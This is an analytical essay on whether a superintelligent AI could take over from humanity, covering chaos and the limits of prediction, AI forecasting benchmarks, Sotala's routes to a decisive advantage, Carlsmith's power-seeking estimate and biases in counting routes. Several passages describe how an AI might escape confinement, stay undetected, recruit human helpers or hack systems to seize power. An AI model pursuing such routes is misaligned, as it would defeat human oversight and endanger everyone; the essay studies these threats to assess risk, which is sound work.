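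Past guerrilla wars offer little encouragement that humans could resist an AI that had already gained more material power than them. According to Arreguín-Toft, guerrillas need a safe place to hide, support from the local population and an enemy that shows some restraint. Russia fought the Murids, Muslim tribes of the Caucasus, for decades without much progress, then won by cutting down the forests of Chechnya and bringing in heavy artillery. An AI that didn't care about human lives or public opinion might show as little restraint.

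The figures also leave out weaker countries that gave in without a fight. Those that fought probably had better prospects, so the weaker side's success rate across all unequal conflicts is probably lower than in these figures.

Arreguín-Toft's measure of power ignores skill, so it can't show whether the cleverer side tended to win. In a 2007 summary, *How a superpower can end up losing to the little guys*, Arreguín-Toft concluded that material power appears to matter most on balance but isn't enough alone. Strategy is one of the things that can outweigh it, and intelligence presumably helps with strategy. Historians can't measure how much it helps, because they would need wars between sides with similar resources, technology and experience but very different levels of intelligence, and humans have fought on both sides of every war.

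## Does more intelligence keep helping when events are hard to predict?

Intelligence may help less in a war than in chess because wars are harder to predict. A chess engine knows exactly which position will follow from a series of moves, but a general who sends troops across a river doesn't know how the enemy, the weather or the troops themselves will behave. If nobody can see far ahead, however clever they are, extra intelligence soon stops helping. This claim, that intelligence has diminishing returns, challenges the premise that a far stronger strategist almost always wins.

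### How small errors grow

A system is chaotic if small differences in how it starts grow exponentially. Weather is the usual example. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) explains that computer simulations forecast the next few days fairly well, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the local climate. At that point the forecaster might as well use the base rate, which is how often something happens in general.

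Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. The number of days for which the forecast is useful is then

useful days = log₂(largest tolerable error / initial error)

If the initial error is a thousandth of what you can tolerate, the forecast lasts about ten days. Each additional ten days or so requires measuring a thousand times more precisely, so a forecast that lasts about thirty days needs a million times the precision of one that lasts ten.

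Thinking harder doesn't improve the measurements either. A superintelligence reading the same thermometers as we do would start with the same errors in its data, though it could build better instruments and get more out of the readings. Heninger and Johnson point out that some uncertainty would remain even then, because quantum effects limit how precisely anyone can measure atoms.

Heninger (2023) uses pinball to show how quickly this limit can matter. The uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round disks on the table. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk (5¹² is about 240 million). Measuring the ball's starting position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

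Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable too. They are less sure about the brain as a whole, since single neurons and small networks behave chaotically in some circumstances and not in others. If they are right, an AI would have trouble with plans that depend on a long chain of human reactions. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a story about such a plan, in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, setting off a sequence of events that no human could understand.

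If each person in such a chain could react in three ways, ten people could produce 59,049 possible sequences of reactions. A planner who could foresee every reaction would have to prepare for only one sequence. Without that foresight, the planner would have to prepare for thousands or risk being unprepared.

Some features of a chaotic system are still predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find patterns in chaotic systems that people have missed, and that it is possible to do much better than humans at many other tasks.

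### Do leaders need to be unusually clever?

Barak and Edelman apply the same idea to strategy. As people try to look further ahead, their errors grow until a sophisticated forecast is no better than a rule of thumb. Barak and Edelman cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's advice to forecasters to skip both the questions that a simple rule can answer and those on which nobody can beat chance. Extra effort helps only on the questions in between. They therefore expect AI to be far better than people at engineering, for example, but not at running a company or a country.

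As evidence, they use the average scores of Swedish men in various occupations on the army's cognitive tests:

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Heads of firms with 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
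| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |

They argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers. But the average head of a large firm scores only at about the 80th percentile, below the average doctor, who earns a third as much.

This is weak evidence. Company heads score higher at larger firms, and at the largest they score almost as high as lawyers, as you would expect if intelligence helped with bigger and more complicated decisions. The figures also show only who gets each job and don't measure how well they do it. Medical schools select students partly by grades, while voters and company boards may care more about confidence or connections, and many clever people don't want to be mayor.

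Barak and Edelman reply that firms pay their leaders so much that they would surely hire cleverer ones if cleverness helped. But a board can do this only if it can tell which leaders are good, and Barak and Edelman themselves say that people often disagree about how well a chief executive has done. The division of jobs into long-term and short-term is questionable too. One reader pointed out that Richard Hamilton had outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem in geometry, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof.

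The biggest problem is that all these averages lie within one standard deviation of each other, so even a perfect study of Swedish mayors and doctors would give us little evidence about a mind far outside the human range.

### AI forecasters catch up

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made a more testable claim, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think both tasks have a high "irreducible error" and that humans are already close to the limit.

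Forecasting is the easier of the two to test. The usual comparison is with superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Forecasters on ForecastBench give probabilities for future events, so no system can have seen the answers. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts.

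ForecastBench starts with the squared gap between the probability and the outcome. If you give 80% to something that happens, the gap is 0.2 and its square is 0.04. ForecastBench then averages these squares, adjusts for question difficulty, and converts the result to a scale. Epoch AI explains that 100 on this scale is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. A score of 76 is roughly what you would get by always giving 76% to the outcome that occurred.

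The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, searches for news, breaks each question into smaller ones and combines the forecasts of several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap like the one between them about 41% of the time. On the market questions, Cassi's system scored 76.6 in August and the superforecasters 75.6 (Dominus, 2026, *The Copier Line*).

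The human score is out of date. It comes from forecasts that 39 superforecasters made in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have been resolved. The AI systems answered later questions, so the comparison depends on the adjustment for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that these superforecasters worked mostly alone and barely updated their forecasts, though they normally do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, but the Forecasting Research Institute also lists the old human data as a weakness and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

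A subtler problem, which Dominus found, is that both the humans and the AIs could see a recent market price for each market question. Copying that price would have scored about 71. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of entries tested, although Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. ForecastBench's baseline models typically scored 68.1 with the price. Without it, they typically scored 51.5, barely better than an uninformed guess. Parity on these questions therefore means that the best AI and the best humans improved on the market by similar, small amounts.

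The forecasting site Metaculus has a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same questions at the same time. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, which it says is too close to zero to show that the humans were better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

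Metaculus also runs a seasonal cup that anyone can enter. Humans took the top two places in spring 2026, but an AI won the summer cup, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* says the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, built it in under 150 hours. The questions included the price of oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. There were only about fifty questions, so luck played a large part. The AI that came third in spring was in 40th place partway through the summer.

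So far, these results are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting. AI has caught up with the best humans but hasn't clearly passed them.

The tests also leave out much of what a planner needs to know. The cup covers only about four months. Most questions are about whether something will happen, but a planner needs to know what would happen if it took some action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried such conditional questions about a year earlier, the AIs did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought AIs were still behind top superforecasters on these questions in November 2026.

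Forecasting scores don't test the prediction about persuasion, and "irreducible error" fits persuasion less well than forecasting. A persuader might foresee a refusal and still be unable to change it, because the other person has good reasons to refuse. But a persuader doesn't have to see far ahead, because each answer shows how the conversation is going. An AI could also make up for ordinary skill by talking to more people. If only one person in a thousand would agree to help it, it should find about ten helpers in 10,000 conversations.

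### How much room is left above the best humans?

AI would have to match human forecasters before surpassing them, whether the limit of forecasting was just above the human level or far beyond it, so matching them wouldn't show where the limit is. Similarly, nobody could have told from Deep Blue's narrow win over Kasparov how far engines would eventually surpass the best grandmasters.

AIs might also level off near human ability for reasons unrelated to the limits of prediction. They learn from human writing, and on ForecastBench they see prices set largely by human traders. The human benchmark is changing too, since many forecasters now use AI for research.

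Some signs suggest that the limit isn't close. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, lists flaws that should be fairly easy to fix. For instance, AIs can't always read web pages that people can. It also mentions harder problems, such as overconfidence and mistakes with probability, but humans have those too.

According to Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Skill could not add 240 days if errors in political forecasts doubled every day, so the errors must grow more slowly than that, at least on the questions in the study.

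The best forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI has since solved one. One such miss could be chance, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that forecasters are missing something they could have known.

The case for a low limit on how much intelligence helps goes back to a 2010 study by Goel, Reeves and colleagues. They found that prediction markets' errors were only about 3% smaller than those of simple statistical models for American football, and 6% smaller for film takings. Daniel Reeves has since argued that most of the remaining error may be impossible to remove. If so, even a superintelligence would predict such events little better than a simple formula does.

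Scott Alexander replied in August 2026 with *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* on Astral Codex Ten, arguing that 3% is a lot in football. Adding the teams' records to a model whose only input was which team was at home reduced its error by only twice as much as then switching to a market did. Leagues also use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, which makes games hard to predict. The film model already included the number of screens showing each film and how often people searched for it, so it had most of the useful information.

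Goel, Reeves and colleagues had anticipated the point about even matches and looked separately at games between winning and losing teams. In those games, the best market was typically wrong by 13.0 points, compared with 13.5 for the model that used the teams' records. That answers part of the objection, but football still seems a poor guide to world events. Alexander calculates that professional forecasters on Metaculus improve on a 50% guess about three times as much as the markets did in football.

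He then estimates the highest score an AI could reach on a scale where professional forecasters score about 35 and a perfect forecaster would score 100. The last column of the table shows the average probability such an AI would give to an event that will happen, when the probability on a prediction market is 50%.

| Assumption | Highest possible score | AI's average probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves on the best humans by as much as markets improved on simple models | 56 | 54% |
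| AI improves on Samotsvety, a leading forecasting team, by as much as Samotsvety improved on other superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| The best humans are as far below the limit in forecasting as in chess | 85 | 62% |

An average gain of 4 to 12 percentage points can reflect larger differences on individual questions, because the average includes events the AI gets wrong. Suppose the AI can sort questions priced at 50% into two equal piles, one in which 64% of the events happen and one in which 36% do. If it gives those probabilities, its average for the events that happen is 0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36%, or about 54%. To reach 62%, it would need piles of about 75% and 25%. A general who could tell which seemingly even battles he had a 75% chance of winning would have a large advantage over one who couldn't.

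The estimates are guesswork, and Alexander admits he did some of the arithmetic on a napkin, with help from AI. The chess row is the least reliable. It assumes that the best humans play about three pawns below the limit, but Leela has beaten grandmasters in blitz games despite starting without a rook, which suggests a larger gap when time is short. More importantly, there is no obvious reason why the distance to the limit should be similar in chess and politics. Alexander puts the chance that AIs will go far beyond top humans at about 70%, and he expects the next year or two to settle the question.

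Extra ability can make forecasts faster and cheaper as well as more accurate. A forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost over $10,000, while the AI company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes about ten minutes. One of Preseen's developers used AI to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months by betting on a prediction market, mostly because the AI could find and exploit many small pricing mistakes. He didn't expect to repeat this because the AI had already made most of the easy profits. The gains from speed also diminish, but an AI could take them before anyone else did.

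### Planning without long forecasts

Heninger argues that if you can't predict what will happen, you can't plan a strategy that works consistently well. Expert pinball players are a counterexample, which he partly acknowledges. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, and repeat. This lets them keep scoring even though nobody can predict a dozen bounces.

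A player like this can correct their course, so they need only short forecasts. If errors double every day but you measure and correct them each morning, they never grow to more than twice their starting size. A commenter on *You can’t predict a game of pinball*, the version of Heninger's article on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of fusion reactors. The hot gas inside them is extremely chaotic, but control systems that are fast rather than clever keep it in place.

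Course correction, which humans can also do, works if the planner can see the results of its actions, respond before errors grow too large and survive its mistakes. An AI that spent years building up money and influence could meet those conditions. A sudden attack would make them much harder to meet, as would a secret plan that people would stop at the first visible slip. Reacting quickly to events also takes less intelligence than foreseeing them, so this reply is better support for the claim that a fast AI could win than for the claim that a clever one must.

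A planner can also make events more predictable. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* quotes a remark attributed to John von Neumann, "What we cannot predict, we shall control", and gives the example of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another. It normally swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. In pinball, a player willing to cheat could steer the ball with a magnet.

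An AI can sometimes succeed by avoiding what it can't predict. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a forum copy of Heninger and Johnson's post, says that a capable AI asked for a plan would find one that doesn't depend on unpredictable things. For example, an AI might break into a computer system because software is easier to predict than a crowd.

How well this works depends on how much power the planner already has. A government can make a city more predictable by imposing a curfew, but an AI with no money or allies can't. The magnet works partly because the ball isn't trying to escape, whereas human opponents could deliberately act unpredictably, or change their systems once they noticed something exploiting them.

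Finally, an AI would only need to foresee events better than its opponents do, and chaos limits human plans too. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that if the argument from chaos ruled out a superintelligence that could plan, it would also rule out humans who could. To show that a superintelligence couldn't predict events much better than people, the argument would have to show that people have already found nearly all the patterns that make the world predictable, which is hard to believe while science keeps progressing.

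But the better forecaster doesn't always win. A slight edge in foresight, like a slight edge in skill, adds up only over many decisions. Unpredictable events act like luck in a game, reducing the value of skill more than the value of a large head start. If neither side could predict events more than a few days ahead, an AI would struggle to turn better judgement into steady gains, and the side with more soldiers, factories and power stations would usually win.

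## How does counting routes raise the probability of takeover?

Unforeseen events can wreck any single plan, however clever the planner. The argument from many routes allows for this, because a takeover needs only one route to work.

### Sotala's routes

Sotala describes four ways an AI could gain a decisive advantage over humanity. In a hardware overhang, the world has enough computing power for very capable AI but lacks the software, so whoever writes the software can suddenly run thousands or millions of AIs. In a speed explosion, AIs design faster computers, then run on them and finish the next design sooner. In an intelligence explosion, AIs design smarter AIs. Power could also shift gradually, as companies and governments hand more and more jobs to machines to save money, until AIs run large parts of society.

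These routes aren't mutually exclusive. A hardware overhang could contribute to a speed explosion, which could lead to an intelligence explosion, and an AI that had gained power gradually could still make a sudden leap. Because several of the four could happen in the same future, adding their probabilities would count that future more than once.

In the 2018 summary, Sotala extended the list. An AI might have only the crucial capabilities, or several AIs might gain power together. An AI might also get free in different ways. It might escape, or its developers might release it for profit, for ideological reasons, out of desperation or because they wrongly thought it was safe. Or it might stay officially confined but give a company advice that had never been wrong, so that nobody dared to ignore it.

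Counting AIs that reach only the lower threshold, a major strategic advantage, makes the list longer still. In one of Sotala's scenarios, many fairly weak AIs rebel and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. That would not be a takeover, so it doesn't count as a route to one, but it could make a later takeover easier by weakening institutions and making it harder for countries to coordinate.

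### The chance that at least one route works

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ works when every route has the same chance. If the chances differ, route 1 fails with probability 1 − p₁, route 2 with probability 1 − p₂, and so on. For independent routes, multiplying these gives the chance that all of them fail, so the chance that at least one works is:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose there are three independent routes to takeover, with a 30%, 10% and 5% chance of working. The chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 60%, so the chance of a takeover is about 40%. Adding the three chances would give 45%, which is too high because it double-counts the cases in which more than one route would work.

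| Number of routes | Chance that each works | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 10 | 20% | 89% |
| 20 | 10% | 88% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |

When each route has a small chance of working, the chance that at least one works depends almost entirely on the sum of those chances, S, and is close to 1 − e^(−S). Ten routes at 20% and twenty at 10% give nearly the same result because both add up to 2. If every route were ten times less likely to work than you thought, finding ten times as many routes would bring the total back to about where it was. Reaching 90% takes 22 routes at 10% each, or 230 at 1% each.

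The formula also supports Sotala's warning about blocking a single pathway. With ten routes at 20% each, completely closing one lowers the chance of a takeover only from 89% to 87%. Closing five lowers it to 67%. All these figures assume independence, which is doubtful if one route can contribute to another.

### Ways to win and ways to fail

People who call AI risk disjunctive may mean that an AI has many ways to win, or that humanity has many ways to fail. Soares's 2022 post is about humanity's ways to fail. He writes that "a lot of things need to go right" for us to survive, and his examples include technical solutions, how AI developers' teams work together, and global coordination.

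This argument runs in the opposite direction from Sotala's, from survival to ruin. Humanity survives only if it clears every hurdle, so failing at any one is enough for ruin. If there were six independent hurdles and humanity had a 70% chance of clearing each, its chance of clearing all six would be about 12%, and the chance of ruin would be about 88%.

One commenter complained that Soares treated it as nearly certain that an early rogue AI would defeat us, without listing this as a premise. So his estimate of over 90% for ruin isn't evidence that there are many routes to takeover, because it rests on the assumption that an AI that opposed us would succeed.

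Either claim could be true without the other. An AI might have fifty routes to takeover, while humanity needed only one reliable technique for giving AIs the right aims. Or an AI might have a single route that always worked, while people had to get ten separate things right to stop anyone from building an AI that would use it.

MIRI's 2023 post makes both kinds of claim, and it quotes Jack Rabuck's explanation of why people talk past each other on this question. After listening to Patel interview Yudkowsky, Rabuck thought that Patel saw human extinction as the end of a long chain of events, so that breaking any link would save us, while Yudkowsky saw survival as the end of a long chain. In Rabuck's view, this was why each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim.

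We can't infer much from the number of hurdles alone. MIRI's post concedes that NASA usually launches its rockets successfully, although many things have to go right at once. If a rocket has 1,000 parts that must all work, and each is 99.99% reliable, the launch succeeds about 90% of the time.

Soares concedes that very good technical work might make coordination less necessary, and that a humanity that cleared one hurdle would probably be good at clearing others. He therefore accepts that our chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances of clearing each hurdle. However many problems he lists, our chance of survival can't be lower than the chance that he is wrong about how competent humanity will be.

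### Each route is a chain

To seize power by a given route, an AI might have to go unnoticed, gain resources, and keep them once people react. The chance that the route works is the chance that the first step succeeds, times the chance that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on.

The best-known calculation of this kind covers the whole course of events rather than one route. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers AI systems that make plans, understand how power over people would help those plans, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. He divides his argument into premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

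| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power against our wishes are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
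| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith considered these numbers uncertain. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The 65% for the first premise now looks low, given how soon many forecasters expect such systems, but raising it to 100% would increase the product only to 8%.

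Only Carlsmith's fifth premise concerns whether an AI could take over. He gives it a probability of 40% for all the misaligned systems together, so the figure already covers every route they might use. It is well below the near-certainty that a long list of routes can produce, even though he assumes that AIs have already done a great deal of damage. This is partly because he expects people to respond to serious incidents with recalls, new laws or even worldwide bans.

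He also discusses eleven things that could affect an AI's success, including secrecy, money, computing power, hacking and social influence. An AI would need to combine most of these, because neither money nor secrecy is enough on its own to take control of the world. It would therefore be a mistake to treat them as eleven separate routes, give each a 10% chance and conclude that there is a 69% chance that at least one succeeds.

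Sotala's table also mixes alternatives with requirements, because an AI must both become powerful and get free, and it could do each in several ways. Suppose there are four ways to become powerful, each with a 20% chance of success, and three ways to get free, each with a 30% chance, all independent. The chance that at least one way works is 59% for power and 66% for freedom, but the chance of achieving both is 39%.

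Small changes in the steps can make a large difference to the total. Take ten independent routes with five steps each:

| Chance of each step | Chance of each route | Chance that at least one of ten works |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 27% |
| 60% | 8% | 55% |
| 70% | 17% | 84% |

Few people could say whether an AI's chance of hiding its activities, for example, is closer to 50% or 70%. If every step is that uncertain, the overall estimate can range from a probable failure to a probable takeover.

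### The multiple-stage fallacy and its mirror image

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver divided the contest into six stages, from "Free-for-all" to "Endgame", and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each one. At 50% each, the chance of passing all six is about 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 74%, and he won the nomination.

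In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky uses this case to warn against multiplying the probabilities of many stages. People tend to judge the later stages without considering what success in the earlier ones would show. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, but it is hard to update that much on events you are only imagining. People may also treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. For example, Trump won so many delegates that the convention fight Silver had allowed for never took place.

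People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. If each of six stages really has a 95% chance, the whole sequence has a 74% chance. Someone wary of overconfidence who gives each stage 80% will get 26%. A sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding more stages.

Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way goes too far, because multiplying is correct as long as each probability takes the earlier stages into account. One commenter who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. One surprising nomination is also little evidence against a 2% forecast, although the gap between 25% and 74% is harder to excuse.

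Yudkowsky also criticized the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replied, in a note added to *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, that each of his probabilities already assumed the earlier steps had succeeded. A commenter doubted that anyone could do this fully for some thirty probabilities. Kaufman's figures gave about a 3% chance that freezing and storage would go well. If both did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make nearly every later step more likely.

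Carlsmith knew of these problems. He notes that his result is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false, and he would add a percentage point or two for this. But he also warns that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to happen for a catastrophe to occur.

People hesitate to give probabilities as low as 1% or 0.1%, just as they hesitate to say 99%, so a long list of routes can lead them to overestimate the chance of takeover. Suppose there are twenty independent routes, each with a 1% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 18%. Someone who gives each route 5%, because 1% sounds too dismissive, will get 64%. With a hundred routes, even someone who gives each only 1% will get 63%, whatever the true chances are.

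Someone who already fears a takeover will be tempted to list more routes, just as a sceptic is tempted to list more stages. The error is harder to catch with routes because the argument usually comes without numbers, leaving listeners to imagine that each route has a fair chance of success.

### One route or five?

It isn't clear what counts as one route. Suppose you think an AI has a 20% chance of taking over through cyberattacks. You could split this into five routes by main target, such as banks or power grids. Splitting it doesn't change the AI's chances, so the total should still be 20%. If the five routes are independent and equally likely, each must then have a chance of about 4.4%. But if you give each one 10%, the total rises to 41%, and if you leave each at 20%, it rises to 67%.

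Sotala's table shows how much the total can depend on how finely the routes are divided. Counted broadly, it has four sources of capability, three ways for an AI to get free, and a choice between one AI and several, which makes 24 combinations. Counting the subheadings separately gives nine sources and nine ways of getting free, which makes 162 combinations. If each combination had an independent 1% chance of leading to takeover, the total probability would be 21% with 24 combinations and 80% with 162. Sotala doesn't do this calculation, but anyone who moves directly from "many combinations" to "almost certain" is doing something like it.

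In principle, the level of detail shouldn't matter, because more specific routes should get smaller probabilities. But people don't reduce the probabilities enough.

### How lists change people's estimates

Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed in *Support Theory* that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. An event usually seems more likely when it is described in more detail. For example, people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes". Adding this kind of detail, which psychologists call unpacking, can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten and make the ones they already had in mind more vivid.

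Experts also give a set of possibilities a higher total probability when more of them are listed separately. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for two diagnoses and "none of the above". The others were given the same list with three more diagnoses added. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Those with the long list gave the same possibilities a total of 69%, divided between the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above". The probability of gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

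In another test, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man who had had a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of one outcome:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |

Exactly one of these possibilities must happen, so their probabilities should add up to 100%, but they came to 164%. Routes to takeover can overlap, so their probabilities can add up to more than 100%, and nobody would notice the same mistake from the total. If people inflated the probabilities of ten independent 10% routes by the same proportion, they would put the chance of a takeover at 83% instead of 65%.

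One possible explanation is that people take a question as a hint that the thing it mentions is likely. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking people to take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The digit was obviously arbitrary, but the estimates for the different numbers still added up to more than 100%.

The problem largely disappears when there are only two possibilities. Redelmeier and colleagues asked some medical students for the chance that the heart attack patient would survive his hospital stay, and others for the chance that he would die there. The average answers, 78% and 21%, add up to 99%. By analogy, asking whether a takeover attempt would succeed or fail should inflate estimates less than asking about ten routes separately.

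Unpacking can also lower an estimate. When the listed examples are all unlikely, people sometimes judge the detailed description less probable than the general one. A list padded with far-fetched routes might therefore make a takeover seem less likely.

### Routes missing from the list

A short list can bias people in the other direction. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people charts of the reasons a car might not start. Some saw a full chart with six branches, such as the battery and the ignition system, plus "all other problems". Others saw a chart with three of the six missing. Everyone estimated how many of 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

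*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that people who saw the full chart assigned 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". For one of the shortened charts, that share should have risen to 46.8% to cover the missing branches. It only doubled, and people blamed the three remaining systems for most of the rest. Car mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened chart also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start overall.

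This is evidence that people underrate the routes nobody has thought of. If an AI has ten independent routes at 10% each but people have thought of only five, they will calculate a 41% chance of takeover when the true chance is 65%. Adding "some other route" to the list would help, but the car experiment suggests that most people would give it too low a probability.

The same research supports the worry about splitting routes. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches, although adding detail to the whole chart had only a small effect.

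The car study can't show which chart led to better estimates, because it didn't compare the answers with real records of breakdowns. The heart attack study compared its estimates with published frequencies, and all four groups had overestimated their outcome. There are no published frequencies for attempted takeovers, so nobody can say whether a particular list of routes has corrected an oversight or made people overestimate the probability.

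Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities described in similar detail. People estimating the chance of a takeover often compare ten carefully described routes with a single phrase such as "or humans stop it". To follow the advice, they would also list ways a takeover could fail. For example, a company might notice missing money, a government might cut off the computing power, another AI might report the plot, or an early attempt might go wrong and lead to a ban. According to Tversky and Koehler, spelling out the alternatives lowers the probability people give to the original event, so this second list should lower their estimates of a takeover.

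## What if the routes fail together, or only one can be tried?

The chance of a takeover depends on how likely each route is to succeed, whether the routes tend to succeed or fail together, and how many of them an AI would get to try. Even correct probabilities for every route wouldn't be enough to calculate it.

### What the separate probabilities leave open

However the routes depend on one another, the chance *P* that at least one works is no lower than the chance of the likeliest route and no higher than the sum of all the chances:

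largest pᵢ ≤ P ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

If the sum is more than 100%, the upper limit is 100%. So for ten routes at 20% each, *P* can be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

If each of ten routes to takeover has a 20% chance of being open, the chance that at least one is open depends on how much they overlap. It is 89% if the routes are independent. It falls to 20% if all ten are open in the same fifth of possible futures, because nine of them then add nothing. It rises to 100% if there are five equally likely futures with two routes open in each, and each route is open in only one future.

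It is hard to imagine routes that so rarely succeed together. It is much easier to think of reasons why they would, such as careless developers or badly secured computers, so the true figure is probably below 89%.

Suppose the world's defences are equally likely to be weak or strong when an AI attempts a takeover. Each route has a 38% chance of success against weak defences and a 2% chance against strong ones, so its average chance is still 20%. Once we know the state of the defences, the routes succeed or fail independently.

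| Defences | Chance that each route works | Chance that at least one of ten works |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 38% | 99% |
| Strong | 2% | 18% |
| Unknown | 20% | 59% |

The total falls from 89% to 59%, even though the estimate for each route stays the same. Adding routes also raises the total less. Twenty routes at 20% would give 99% if they were independent, but here they give only 67%.

In this example, finding one route closed suggests that the defences are strong, so the chance that each of the others is open falls from 20% to 16%. After five closed routes, it is 5%.

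### Conditions that every route needs

The state of the defences is a common cause, a single condition that makes several routes succeed or fail together. Some common causes may be strictly necessary. If no route can work without a certain condition, the chance of a takeover can't be higher than the chance that the condition holds. When the condition has probability *c* and each route has an overall chance *p*, the formula for independent routes becomes:

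P = c × [1 − (1 − p/c)ⁿ]

The part in square brackets is never more than 1, so *P* never exceeds *c*. If the condition holds half the time and each route then has a 40% chance, each route still has a 20% chance overall. With ten routes, *P* is 49.7%, and even with a thousand it couldn't be more than 50%.

The routes could fail together if they share a condition, and one plausible condition is that the AI stays undetected until it no longer depends on people's goodwill. A plan to steal money and a plan to win over officials have little in common, but the same engineer reading the AI's logs could end both.

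Every route also depends on access to computing power, and the most capable AIs need many specialised chips. If an AI's developers could switch off its chips and it had no copies elsewhere, they could stop it whichever route it had chosen.

An AI also needs a way to act physically, through either robots or people willing to work for it. Robots could make this condition much easier to meet. RAND, an American research organisation that works on national security, warns that a software update could one day give a hostile AI control of millions of robots.

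Finally, an AI that got rid of its human operators would have to survive without human upkeep.

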